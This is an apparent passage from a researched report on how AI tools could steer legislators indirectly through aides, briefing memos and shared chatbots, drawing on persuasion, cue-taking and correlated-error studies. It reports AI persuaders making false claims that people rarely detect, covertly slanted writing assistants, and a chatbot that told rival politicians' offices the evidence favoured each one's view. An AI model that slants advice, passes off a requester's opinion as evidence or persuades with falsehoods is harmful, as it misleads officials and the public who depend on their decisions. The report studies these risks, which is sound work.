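Influence is less gradual than the illustration suggests, because aides often pass on recommendations, and a small change in an aide's view can reverse her recommendation. If her support for the licence rises from 45 to 55, her memo may end with "approve" instead of "reject". Reversals were common among the volunteers. Of those who at first opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. If the member usually does what her aide recommends, a modest shift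 in the aide's view can completely reverse the member's position, so passing the message on amplifies the AI's influence.

### What legislators pick up from each other

Few experiments on persuasion involve real officials, but the political scientist Adam Zelizer ran two in the lower chamber of a Southern state legislature. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), he studied cue-taking, in which legislators base a position on that of a colleague they trust. He worked with a caucus whose staff briefed randomly chosen legislators on particular bills. Because many legislators shared an office suite, he could also look at those who were not briefed themselves but had an officemate who was. He then counted who cosponsored each bill.

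Zelizer (2018) estimates, from the two experiments combined, that a briefing raised legislators' cosponsorship by 5.3 percentage points (*Supplementary Materials*). A briefing for an officemate raised it by 3.6 points, about two thirds as much. When both officemates were due for a briefing, cosponsorship rose by 12.1 points, more than the sum of the separate effects. Hearing about a bill from a colleague seems to have added to what legislators learned from staff rather than replacing it.

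That two thirds is the closest thing here to a measured value of *r* for real officials, but it isn't very solid. In the first experiment, the officemate's briefing had no effect by itself. In the second, its estimated effect was 6.4 points, larger than the 4.4 points for a briefing received in person, though both figures are uncertain enough that they may not really differ. The share that survives one retelling could therefore be anywhere from none to all.

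The second experiment also compared briefings from the caucus's staff, which raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points, with briefings from an advocate, which raised it by 0.7. The difference could easily be due to chance, since each estimate has a standard error of more than 3.5 points. If it is real, it weakens the case that a contact limit is enough, because the same kind of information would have more effect when it comes from an insider.

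Zelizer offers a simple account of why a briefing might work even if it doesn't change what a legislator expects a bill to do. Suppose a legislator wants policy to land at a point *x*ᵢ and isn't sure where a bill would put it. Her expected utility from the bill is

−(*x̄* − *x*ᵢ)² − *V*

where *x̄* is her best guess at the bill's effect and *V* is the variance, a measure of her uncertainty. Information can raise her support by moving *x̄* closer to what she wants, or simply by reducing *V*. An aide who tells a nervous member that somebody has looked into the licence and found nothing alarming may win her vote without making any argument for it. The aide's reassurance would have the same effect if the system had supplied it and it was wrong.

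These bills were mostly uncontroversial. Many never came to a vote, and nearly all of those that did passed unanimously. A legislator gives up very little by cosponsoring such a bill, so the same cue might have much less effect in a fight over a licence that her party opposes.

Research on Congress gives some reason to think that cues affect real votes too. *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong, 2020) examined legislators who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. According to a Niskanen Center summary, colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. The friendships already existed, so the change seems to have been in how much the new committee members knew.

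### Why the keenest supporter may not persuade anyone

A cue works only if the recipient thinks it contains information. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) uses this premise to model how a sponsor gets a proposal through a committee. A company applying to the licensing board would be such a sponsor.

*Consensus building* (2007), the working-paper version, starts with one committee member. She will either gain *G* from the proposal or lose *L*, and she begins with a probability *p* that she will gain. She can find out for certain by studying the sponsor's report, which costs her *c* in time and effort. If she can't study it, she approves only when her expected gain is at least zero, which means

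*p* ≥ *L* / (*G* + *L*)

She studies the report only if she is unsure enough about the proposal to make that worthwhile. Otherwise she decides without reading it, rejecting the proposal if *p* is below *c*/*G* and approving it if *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*.

If *G* and *L* are 1 and *c* is 0.2, a board member would approve without reading the report if her *p* is at least 0.5, and would read it only if her *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. In this example, the five most favourable members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the other four are below 0.4. We also assume that whatever benefits one member benefits everyone who was more favourable to begin with.

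The company needs the fifth member's vote. If she reads the report herself, she approves with probability 0.4. If the third member reads it instead, that member approves with probability 0.7. If the third member approves, the fifth member puts her own chance of gaining at 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. That is above 0.5, so she votes yes without reading the report. The company's chance of a licence rises from 40% to 70%. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade, and the third member the informational pivot.

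The two keenest members can't fill this role because everyone knows they would have approved without reading, so the fifth member learns nothing from their approval. The cascade would also fail if the members' interests were unrelated, because the third member's gain would then be no evidence that the fifth would gain too.

The model is about voting members, but its logic also applies to staff. Praise from an aide who praises every new AI product counts for little, but an aide who shares the member's concerns and is known for checking details could swing a vote. A board that wants to know where indirect influence might enter should therefore pay attention to its most careful staff as well as to the system's known fans.

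The model is too optimistic about committees in one respect. It assumes that anyone who studies the report learns the truth, so the fifth member can reasonably take the third member's approval as a good sign. But volunteers in the 2026 experiments could barely tell accurate claims from false ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up. If the system has misled the third member, the fifth will still treat her approval as the result of a careful reading. Caillaud and Tirole also leave out rival sponsors, who in practice would tell the third member what the report omitted.

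### Advice passed along a chain

In Caillaud and Tirole's model, the sponsor gives a member evidence that the member can check. But much office advice is what economists call cheap talk, claims that are free to make and that the listener can't verify. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models what happens when such claims reach a decision-maker only through a chain of people, each of whom may want to influence the decision.

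Their main result is that adding people to the chain can't improve the information that reaches the decision-maker in a pure equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour in which nobody randomises and nobody could do better by acting differently. In these equilibria, the order of the go-betweens makes no difference, so one heavily biased aide does the same damage at the start of the chain as at the end. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2011), in the *Supplementary appendix*, also show that making any one go-between more biased can only shrink the set of possible outcomes.

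These simpler results do not hold in general once people randomise what they pass on. Ambrus and colleagues find that go-betweens can then improve the flow of information, but they also give a condition under which the simpler results cover every equilibrium.

The result is about how much information reaches an official, and an official who receives less information can still make a worse decision. It therefore doesn't show that an AI's message can only get weaker on the way. The chain also stays honest in the model because decision-makers know the bias of everyone in it and discount what they hear accordingly. Hidden authorship removes that safeguard. A member who knows that her aide leans towards new technology can allow for that, but she can't allow for an AI system's bias if she doesn't know that the aide's paragraph came from the system.

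A related model by Mahzoon deals with information that people can hide as it goes up a hierarchy. To analyze the model, it is enough to study equilibria in which only the first person in the chain conceals anything. If offices work at all like this, questioning the aide who delivered the memo would reveal little, because she passed on everything she had and the missing facts were left out before anything reached her.

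### Are officials harder to persuade than volunteers?

Someone who has worked in a legislature might doubt that these experiments apply to officials. Both of Hackenburg's projects recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants had agreed to talk about politics and had no reason to defend a position afterwards. An official is busy, belongs to a party, and may have told voters what she thinks of AI in hospitals. She also hears from the other side, and she probably wouldn't spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about a licence.

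The 2026 data slightly support this objection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures measure the AI's advantage over humans, not its total effect, but they suggest weaker results with experts. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently, and that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

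The AI could persuade the official's aide instead of the official. The aide may have no public position on the licence and no voters to face. Spending a quarter of an hour reading dense material, which looks like the most artificial condition in the experiments, is a normal part of the aide's job. Once the aide is convinced, the official would hear the AI's argument from someone she has trusted for years, and that trust is something the AI lacks.

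The reply is plausible, but it assumes that aides resemble volunteers more than officials. Aides know their subject better than the average Prolific user, and they will be blamed if a memo is wrong. They can also look things up. If an AI makes 37 checkable claims and 19% are false, the overall rate in the 2025 experiments, about seven will be false. An aide who checks three at random has nearly an even chance of finding at least one. But if all three are true, she may trust the other 34 more than she should.

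An easily persuaded aide also matters only if the member listens to her. On an issue that divides the parties, the member may have decided how to vote before the memo arrives, in which case the aide's opinion makes little difference. The aide has most influence on technical questions where the member has no settled view, such as whether a diagnostic system's error rate in a few pilot hospitals would be the same across the state.

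## Can an official be steered through staff and briefing authors?

An aide can change how an official votes by choosing which options to list in a briefing memo, without changing the official's values or her opinion of the proposal. Suppose one member of the licensing board would most like to let the hospital system into ten more hospitals and review the results after a year. If she can't have that, she would rather reject the application than approve it for the whole state. She will vote no if her memo lists only statewide approval and rejection, but will vote for the limited licence if the memo includes it.

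### What staff and briefing authors control

Staff and briefing authors largely control which issues reach the official, which evidence she sees and how the draft is worded, as well as the list of options. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, describe how this works in the US Congress, where a House member may have up to 18 full-time staff. Aides told them that offices generally log every call, email and letter in a database that can sort them by issue. At weekly meetings to set priorities, staff review the issues constituents have raised most. The chief of staff or legislative director combines this with material from interest groups, think tanks and others to recommend, for instance, voting for a bill.

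AI tools already help with much of this work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, describes aides using chatbots to sort constituent mail, write speeches and draft amendments. The choice of witnesses determines much of the evidence members hear, and one Republican aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions.

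Briefing authors want such tools too. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to analyse legislative data for its research arm, the Congressional Research Service. Most of this is ordinary office work and may involve no attempt to influence anyone. But if a tool is slanted, its slant can enter the work at a stage the official rarely sees.

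### Believing the AI and copying it

An aide who passes the hospital system's output to a member may have come to believe it, or may have copied it without forming a view. If she believes it, she will defend it in a meeting and raise it again when the licence is due for renewal, and her memo may not contain a sentence the system wrote. Copying limits the system's influence to the document, but the system doesn't have to persuade her first. The member can often tell which she did by asking a follow-up question, because an aide who only copied won't have much of an answer.

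In 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. An aide had pasted a chatbot's answer into the summary and left a time stamp and the words "Claude responded" in the first line. Luna told the Washington Post that many staff use chatbots and that she wasn't going to criticise him for it. The mistake seems to have done no harm, but an aide who misses a time stamp in the first line would probably also miss slanted wording further down.

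Experiments with writing assistants have measured changes in the text and the writer's opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model. It suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made it argue in favor of social media with one group and against it with the other. Writers could accept its suggestion word by word, ask for a new one, or ignore it. Afterwards they answered a survey about their own opinions, and 500 other people judged which side each sentence took.

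The assistant made participants about twice as likely to argue its side in their text. It also shifted their survey answers, with 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media saying that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Participants with an assistant still did most of the writing themselves. They wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and accepted only 11.5% whole. Haste explains part of the effect on the text, since people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant more closely. But the text of those who took four to six minutes still shifted about half as much as that of the fastest group.

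The text shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations and the writers' own opinions by about 0.2. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that what people wrote leaned further towards the assistant's side than their own opinions did. A member who reads an aide's AI-assisted memo as the aide's own view could be misled in the same way. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how a writer's use of AI changes others' perceptions of the writer and her opinions.

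Few participants noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those the assistant agreed with and 30% of those it disagreed with. These results are limited because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant very strong and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. They also surveyed people within minutes of the writing task, so nobody knows whether the change in opinion lasted.

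Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Many people do have settled opinions on some of these. The sample was about 2,500 people, and opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, an aggregator's summary. That is an eighth of the scale's range, and the shift reportedly occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

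Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the biased suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that they affected people of all political leanings. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. If the same is true of aides, an on-screen notice that the assistant may be biased will do little to protect the member who reads the memo.

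The researchers propose that a suggestion works better than an argument because people end up writing the biased view themselves, and writing something down can change what they think. Jakesch and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, that people without firm attitudes infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. This remains a hypothesis, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers do not understand in detail how biased suggestions bring new ideas into a text.

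If the explanation is right, it may not apply fully to aides. Speechwriters often write things they don't believe, and may be used to keeping their opinions separate from their writing. Aides who ask a chatbot for a whole draft, instead of accepting suggestions as they type, presumably copy more and write less, and so may change their minds less. But an aide with no settled view of a diagnostic system's error rate may be especially likely to infer an opinion from her own draft.

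### Common, faulty, or decisive?

There is strong evidence that congressional staff use AI a lot. The House bought 6,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in 2025, and about half are now in use. Both chambers have also approved other chatbots for official work. Press coverage often conflates the claim that AI text is common in Congress with two others, that the text is faulty and that it steers decisions.

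In August 2026 Politico's Owen Dahlkamp reported that congressional staff and outside groups were drafting bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the drafts were reaching the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers check and prepare legislation. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* describes his report, which drew on interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. Four staffers involved in drafting told him that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

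Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the first 60 days of the current one. Over the first 13 months, the rise was only 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. Neither figure measures AI drafting, because a count of requests doesn't show how many of the drafts came from a chatbot. AI could also have added a lot of work that the count doesn't show, if each request now takes longer to handle.

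Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried to measure AI text directly in a pilot study, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*. They collected 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources and compared those from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before chatbots were widespread. They ran the documents through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits each document into segments, classifies each segment, and returns the fraction flagged as AI-generated.

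In 2021, the average fraction of text the detector flagged per document was close to zero for every source. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The average was 5% for the American sources (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese ones (2% to 12%). These figures are not the share of documents that were AI-written.

The highest American score, 10%, was for *Military Review*, an army journal of essays on doctrine and operations. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, scored 13%. But the two American sources closest to AI policymaking showed no signal. They were the news output of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a set of AI-related documents from the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

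We can conclude very little from the White House result, because the 2026 sample contained only five documents. Even if one in ten of the office's documents contained AI text that Pangram could detect, a random sample of five would include none of them 59% of the time. The Federal Register sample had 86 documents, so its result is much harder to attribute to chance.

Paraphrasing can defeat detectors, and they may do worse on kinds of text they weren't built for. Atkinson and O'Bryan couldn't distinguish passages an AI drafted from those it only edited or summarised. There is limited independent evidence on how well Pangram, the detector they used, handles Chinese, and its maker helped fund the study. The researchers say they chose it because independent evaluations rated it the strongest commercial detector. The documents are public, so others could repeat the test with a different detector.

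Even a perfect detector would find only copied text. If an aide was persuaded by the hospital system's case and wrote the memo in her own words, the memo would score zero. Outsiders also usually can't test internal memos, which are probably where briefing authors have most of their influence.

Decent evidence, though much of it anecdotal, also suggests that AI drafts are often faulty. Somebody who had advised the Office of Legislative Counsel on the technology told Politico that the office's lawyers spent longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would have taken to write them from scratch. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Others described wrong citations, and definitions of "state" that could exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

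The Congressional Research Service had similar trouble when it tested AI on bill summaries. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1 counts 3,000 summaries, so fewer than 90 met them. But Warren Burke, who now heads the Office of Legislative Counsel, testified that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a human or a computer produced it.

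Errors like these don't show that AI is steering anyone, because a wrong citation doesn't favour either side of a debate. A memo that is accurate in every line can still favour the licence through what it leaves out, and a lawyer who checks the citations will pass it. The definition of "state" falls between these two cases. It is a plain error, but it would change who gets the money without anyone having argued for the change or been persuaded of it.

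There is little evidence that AI text has steered official decisions. Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. This finding is narrow, because a mostly human bill could contain one decisive paragraph from a chatbot, and one staffer said people who use AI tend not to talk about it. To show steering, a researcher would need evidence that the tool favored one side of the issue, that its slant survived the aide's editing, and that the official relied on the result and would otherwise have decided differently.

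The writing experiments show that a slant can survive editing, at least by paid volunteers. Older research, which Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues summarise, suggests that officials rely on their staff. After extensive fieldwork in the 1970s, Michael Malbin concluded that some congressional aides faithfully represented their members, while many others shaped legislation on their own initiative. Montgomery and Nyhan (2016) found that members of Congress who exchange senior staff more often behave more alike than their characteristics would predict. Staff may well cause some of that similarity, although members who think alike may also hire from each other.

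The hardest thing to find out is what the official would otherwise have decided, because no one can read the memo her aide would have written without the chatbot. Researchers could ask one group of briefing authors to work with a slanted assistant and another to work without it, then compare the options and evidence in their memos. This would measure the effect on briefings, though no legislature would allow the experiment on real votes.

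### Do staff filter what they pass on?

Aides know their subject, usually share their boss's politics, and can lose their jobs if they embarrass her. They therefore have the knowledge and motive to catch an AI's bad argument before it reaches the official, and an argument that does reach her may be better than the one the AI wrote.

Some offices filter AI output. The Congressional Research Service rejected almost everything its AI produced. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her staff use AI to streamline their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches, and her office makes unannounced checks. Sydney Broome, press secretary to a Louisiana congressman, told the Washington Post that she uses Claude to find a reporter's email address but not to write to the reporter.

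Others have hardly any filter. A former senior Republican aide described his office's use of chatbots as a "free-for-all". Most of the staff interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's article didn't know their own chamber's rules, and nobody could name a case of formal discipline for breaking them. Some state legislators have no aide to do the filtering. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, speeches and legislation. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* quotes a similar account of Vermont and many other states, where legislators have no offices or paid staff. A limit on direct contact would protect these legislators only if it also covered conversations they start themselves.

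Slotkin's rule on final products is aimed at copying. An aide could spend an hour asking a chatbot about AI in hospitals, be persuaded by its answers, and write the whole memo herself without breaking the rule. The office's checks would not catch this, because there would be no AI text to find.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested one part of the claim that staff are experts. In August 2016 they surveyed 101 chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 congressional offices, asking them to estimate what percentage of their member's constituents supported each of five policies. They then compared these guesses with estimates of actual support from large public surveys.

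Of these senior aides, 91% underestimated constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, which ranged from 73% to 95% across constituencies, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

Aides with more years in Congress did no better. Aides whose boss faced a close election generally did no better either, even though they had the most to lose by misjudging voters. The errors were related to the aides' own opinions. Errors by supporters and opponents of a policy differed by 17 to 36 percentage points, depending on the policy. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups also tended to make larger errors.

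These are correlations, so the researchers added a list experiment, a way of asking a question that people may not want to answer honestly. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a representative from a business. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their member's campaign. Each aide reported only how many on the list had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which suggests that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from talking to a donor group.

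The experiment is weak evidence that outsiders can change what senior aides think. The standard error is 27 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or close to 100%. The question also asked about a conversation with a donor group, not the effect of its money, and aides may gain a new perspective without changing their minds.

The survey has other limits. Fewer than one in ten of the invited aides took part, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues didn't measure whether the misjudgements affected policy. Guessing the results of an opinion poll is also a different skill from reading a pilot study, so an aide who is bad at the first could still be very good at the second. But the survey gives us a reason to doubt that long experience alone makes staff a reliable filter.

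Partisan staff may catch only the slants they disagree with. In Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment, people accepted more suggestions from an assistant that agreed with them and were less likely to notice that it was biased. An aide who dislikes the hospital licence would probably check the system's case line by line, while one who already favours it might accept the same case with little scrutiny. A member whose staff all share her views is then poorly protected against slants she would welcome, because her staff mainly catch those she would have rejected anyway.

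Being answerable to the official also works best against mistakes she can see. A fake citation can embarrass her in public, and she will want to know who put it there. She is much less likely to ask why a memo listed two options when there were three.

The people who review drafts can also run short of time. The Office of Legislative Counsel prepared 30,494 bills in the last Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has hired more lawyers since then, but their average experience has fallen by 22% since the Congress that began in 2019. If the lawyers spend their days correcting AI's citations, they have less time to check whether a draft does what the member wanted.

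A second reader helps more if they disagree with the memo's slant. Suppose two aides read the same memo, and aides notice a slant as often as the volunteers did, 10% of the time when they agree with it and 30% when they don't. If both agree with the slant, both miss it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If one disagrees, that falls to 63% (0.9 × 0.7), which is part of the case for separate briefing teams. Professional staff would probably catch more than volunteers do. But the calculation assumes the two aides judge the memo independently, and they may not if both check it with the same chatbot.

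## What happens when officials and their advisers rely on the same AI tools?

Two aides who check a memo with the same chatbot may both miss the same slant, and the problem extends beyond their office. A human go-between usually works for one member. If the go-between gets the hospital system's error rate wrong, the member may hear a different figure from a colleague, a reporter or an opponent of the licence. If they all use the same AI tool, it can give them all the same wrong figure in the same week. The member then hears it from several people she trusts for different reasons, and she takes their agreement as a sign that somebody has checked.

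Critics may not correct the error either. If they ask the same tool for weaknesses in the company's case and it leaves one out, they may never raise it, and the member will take their silence to mean there was none. Once a newspaper has printed the wrong figure, a chatbot that searches the web can also cite the article as confirmation to the next aide who asks.

A shared tool has the advantage that a correction can spread as widely as the mistake did. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is harder when officials and their advisers all agree.

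### Six reports of one finding

One board member thinks there is a 10% chance that the system would work as well in small rural hospitals as it did in the pilot. Over the next month she gets six reports that it would, from her aide, the board's briefing author, a colleague's aide, a hospital manager, a patient group and a local newspaper. Suppose each report is three times as likely to reach her if the claim is true as if it is false.

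The calculation is easiest in odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the odds by three:

(1/9) × 3⁶ = 729/9 = 81

Odds of 81 to 1 are a probability of 81/82, or about 99%. Six fairly weak reports have made her almost certain.

Now suppose all six people got the claim from one chatbot, which took it from a company press release. She has only one independent report, so the odds rise only to 3/9, a probability of 25%. If she doesn't know about the common source, she will be 99% sure of a claim that has a 25% chance of being true.

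Her reasoning is fine, but she is wrong about where the reports came from. It would be hard for her to find out, because each person puts the claim in their own words and the chatbot may have worded it differently for each of them.

Most real cases would fall in between. If the hospital manager and the patient group had checked the claim against their own records, the member would have three independent reports instead of one, and her belief should rise to 75%. Her belief should depend on how many people added evidence, not on how many passed the claim on.

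### Do different chatbots make different mistakes?

The six people might have used six chatbots built by rival companies. Different chatbots often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

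Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers would tempt almost anybody. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test closer to the work of a legislative office, reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Tempting wrong answers may explain part of that agreement. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but counting votes didn't reveal which.

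For the board member, it makes little difference whether the models share a mistake because of their training or because the question is a trap. She needs to know how much a second and third opinion are worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated this for models that judge which of two responses is better. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

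*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an average correlation of 0.56 on 400 pairs of responses. The three together were therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from smaller, openly available models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5.

Putting these correlations into the board example gives a rough idea of what six reports from different chatbots might be worth.

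| Correlation between errors | Independent reports that six are worth | Belief the member should have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6 | 99% |
| 0.21 (smaller open models) | 2.9 | 73% |
| 0.56 (three leading models) | 1.6 | 39% |
| 1 (a single source) | 1 | 25% |

The two middle rows are only illustrations. They assume that evidence adds up in a simple way, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the formula doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. The leading models were right 91% to 93% of the time, so when they agreed, they were usually right, but their agreement wasn't much better evidence than one model's answer alone.

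Switching to another company's model may not help much. In the same tests, leading models from different companies shared errors about as strongly (0.42) as three models from Google did (0.40). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that checking one model's verdicts with a model from another family left the errors just as similar. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models estimated unknown quantities, 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

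There are exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude and Gemini, the two that deviated least. The other eight models had an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini may have made errors too small to show a pattern, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every pair of chatbots is equally redundant.

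Average correlations can also understate how often every model is wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong on that problem. Still, the result suggests that a board could test its chatbots in pairs, find them reasonably different, and underestimate how often they all fail together.

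### Have the shared errors reached people yet?

Most of these tests have known answers, unlike many policy questions. Forecasting is somewhat closer to an official's work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all fairly old now, on 568 events from the prediction website Metaculus. The models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This probably overstates how similar the models are, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. An event that surprises everybody pushes all the errors the same way, even if the forecasters have nothing else in common.

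Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared human forecasts from before and after the launch. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both were closer to what eventually happened. He detected no further effect, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size he estimated, so it can't rule one out. The humans were also much more accurate than the models, which gave them little reason to defer. An aide with an hour to learn about diagnostic software has more reason to do so.

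The tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025 are a possible case from government. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the figures and noticed that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* cites the episode but says nobody can prove a chatbot was involved. The formula was simple enough for officials to have thought of it themselves.

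### Answers that depend on who is asking

Six aides who use the same chatbot may get different answers because they will ask in different ways. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Germany and Switzerland that investigates automated systems, tested how much the details of a request could affect the answer.

In one test, the prompt came from a supposed policy analyst preparing a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. It contained two emails, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a politician in the centre-left SPD, and one from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both offices said they wanted to be evidence-based and acknowledge uncertainties, and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. In its draft replies, the chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation, both with medium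 confidence.

The test can't show whether the politician's name, the stated worries or the instruction to be helpful reversed the answer, although AlgorithmWatch presents the reversal as the effect of changing the politician. The email from Esken's office worried that big companies would entrench their power without robust rules, while the one from Merz's office worried about the cost of complying with them. The prompt also told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. In an actual office these would usually come together, and the aide would get her boss's opinion back presented as evidence.

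In the other test, the chatbot rated a short argument that climate policy needs nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research centre, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot explained that the foundation was very unlikely to have taken such a position. Many people would conclude the opposite, that an argument must be good if it has convinced an opponent.

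AlgorithmWatch describes its tests as small and preliminary, and says they don't measure how often such changes occur. Similar changes to a prompt sometimes produced no reversal, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that the request asked it to support a particular assumption.

Michele Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch report, gives further reasons for caution about the nuclear ratings in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). He explains that both came from a single conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, so the earlier ratings were part of the model's input when it gave the later ones. The argument had scored 0.72 with no named source. In 8 of his 26 test conversations, with Claude and GPT-4o, the source made no difference. Loi has withdrawn his earlier estimates of the effect's size and political direction.

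He then ran a better test. He registered the plan in advance and collected 2,976 ratings of six fixed arguments, requesting each rating separately. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.64 when it came from the College Republicans and 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group. An argument about civil rights scored nearly the same from either source, 0.72 and 0.74. A general preference for one group would have affected both arguments, so the gap must depend on how the source and the argument fit together. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

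Loi thinks models should take sources into account. When nobody can check a claim directly, it matters who made it and what they stood to lose. But he objects that the models sometimes confuse whether a group really said something with whether the argument is good.

The harm to the board would come from seeing the same misjudgement in several memos. Suppose a nurses' union known for opposing AI in hospitals writes in support of the licence. One sceptical aide might play the letter down in one memo. But if five offices use the same summariser, and it rates the letter as weak because supporting AI is out of character for the union, all five memos will play it down and the members will think five people weighed it.

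But a chatbot that adapts to each user is also less likely to unite the whole board behind one mistake. It would tend to produce agreement within each camp, with each convinced that the evidence supported it. Search habits also reinforce each camp's beliefs. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found, across 21 studies with tools that included Google, ChatGPT and Bing, that people's existing beliefs influence their search terms. The tools then return narrow results, which limits how far people change their minds.

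### Search rankings and planted pages

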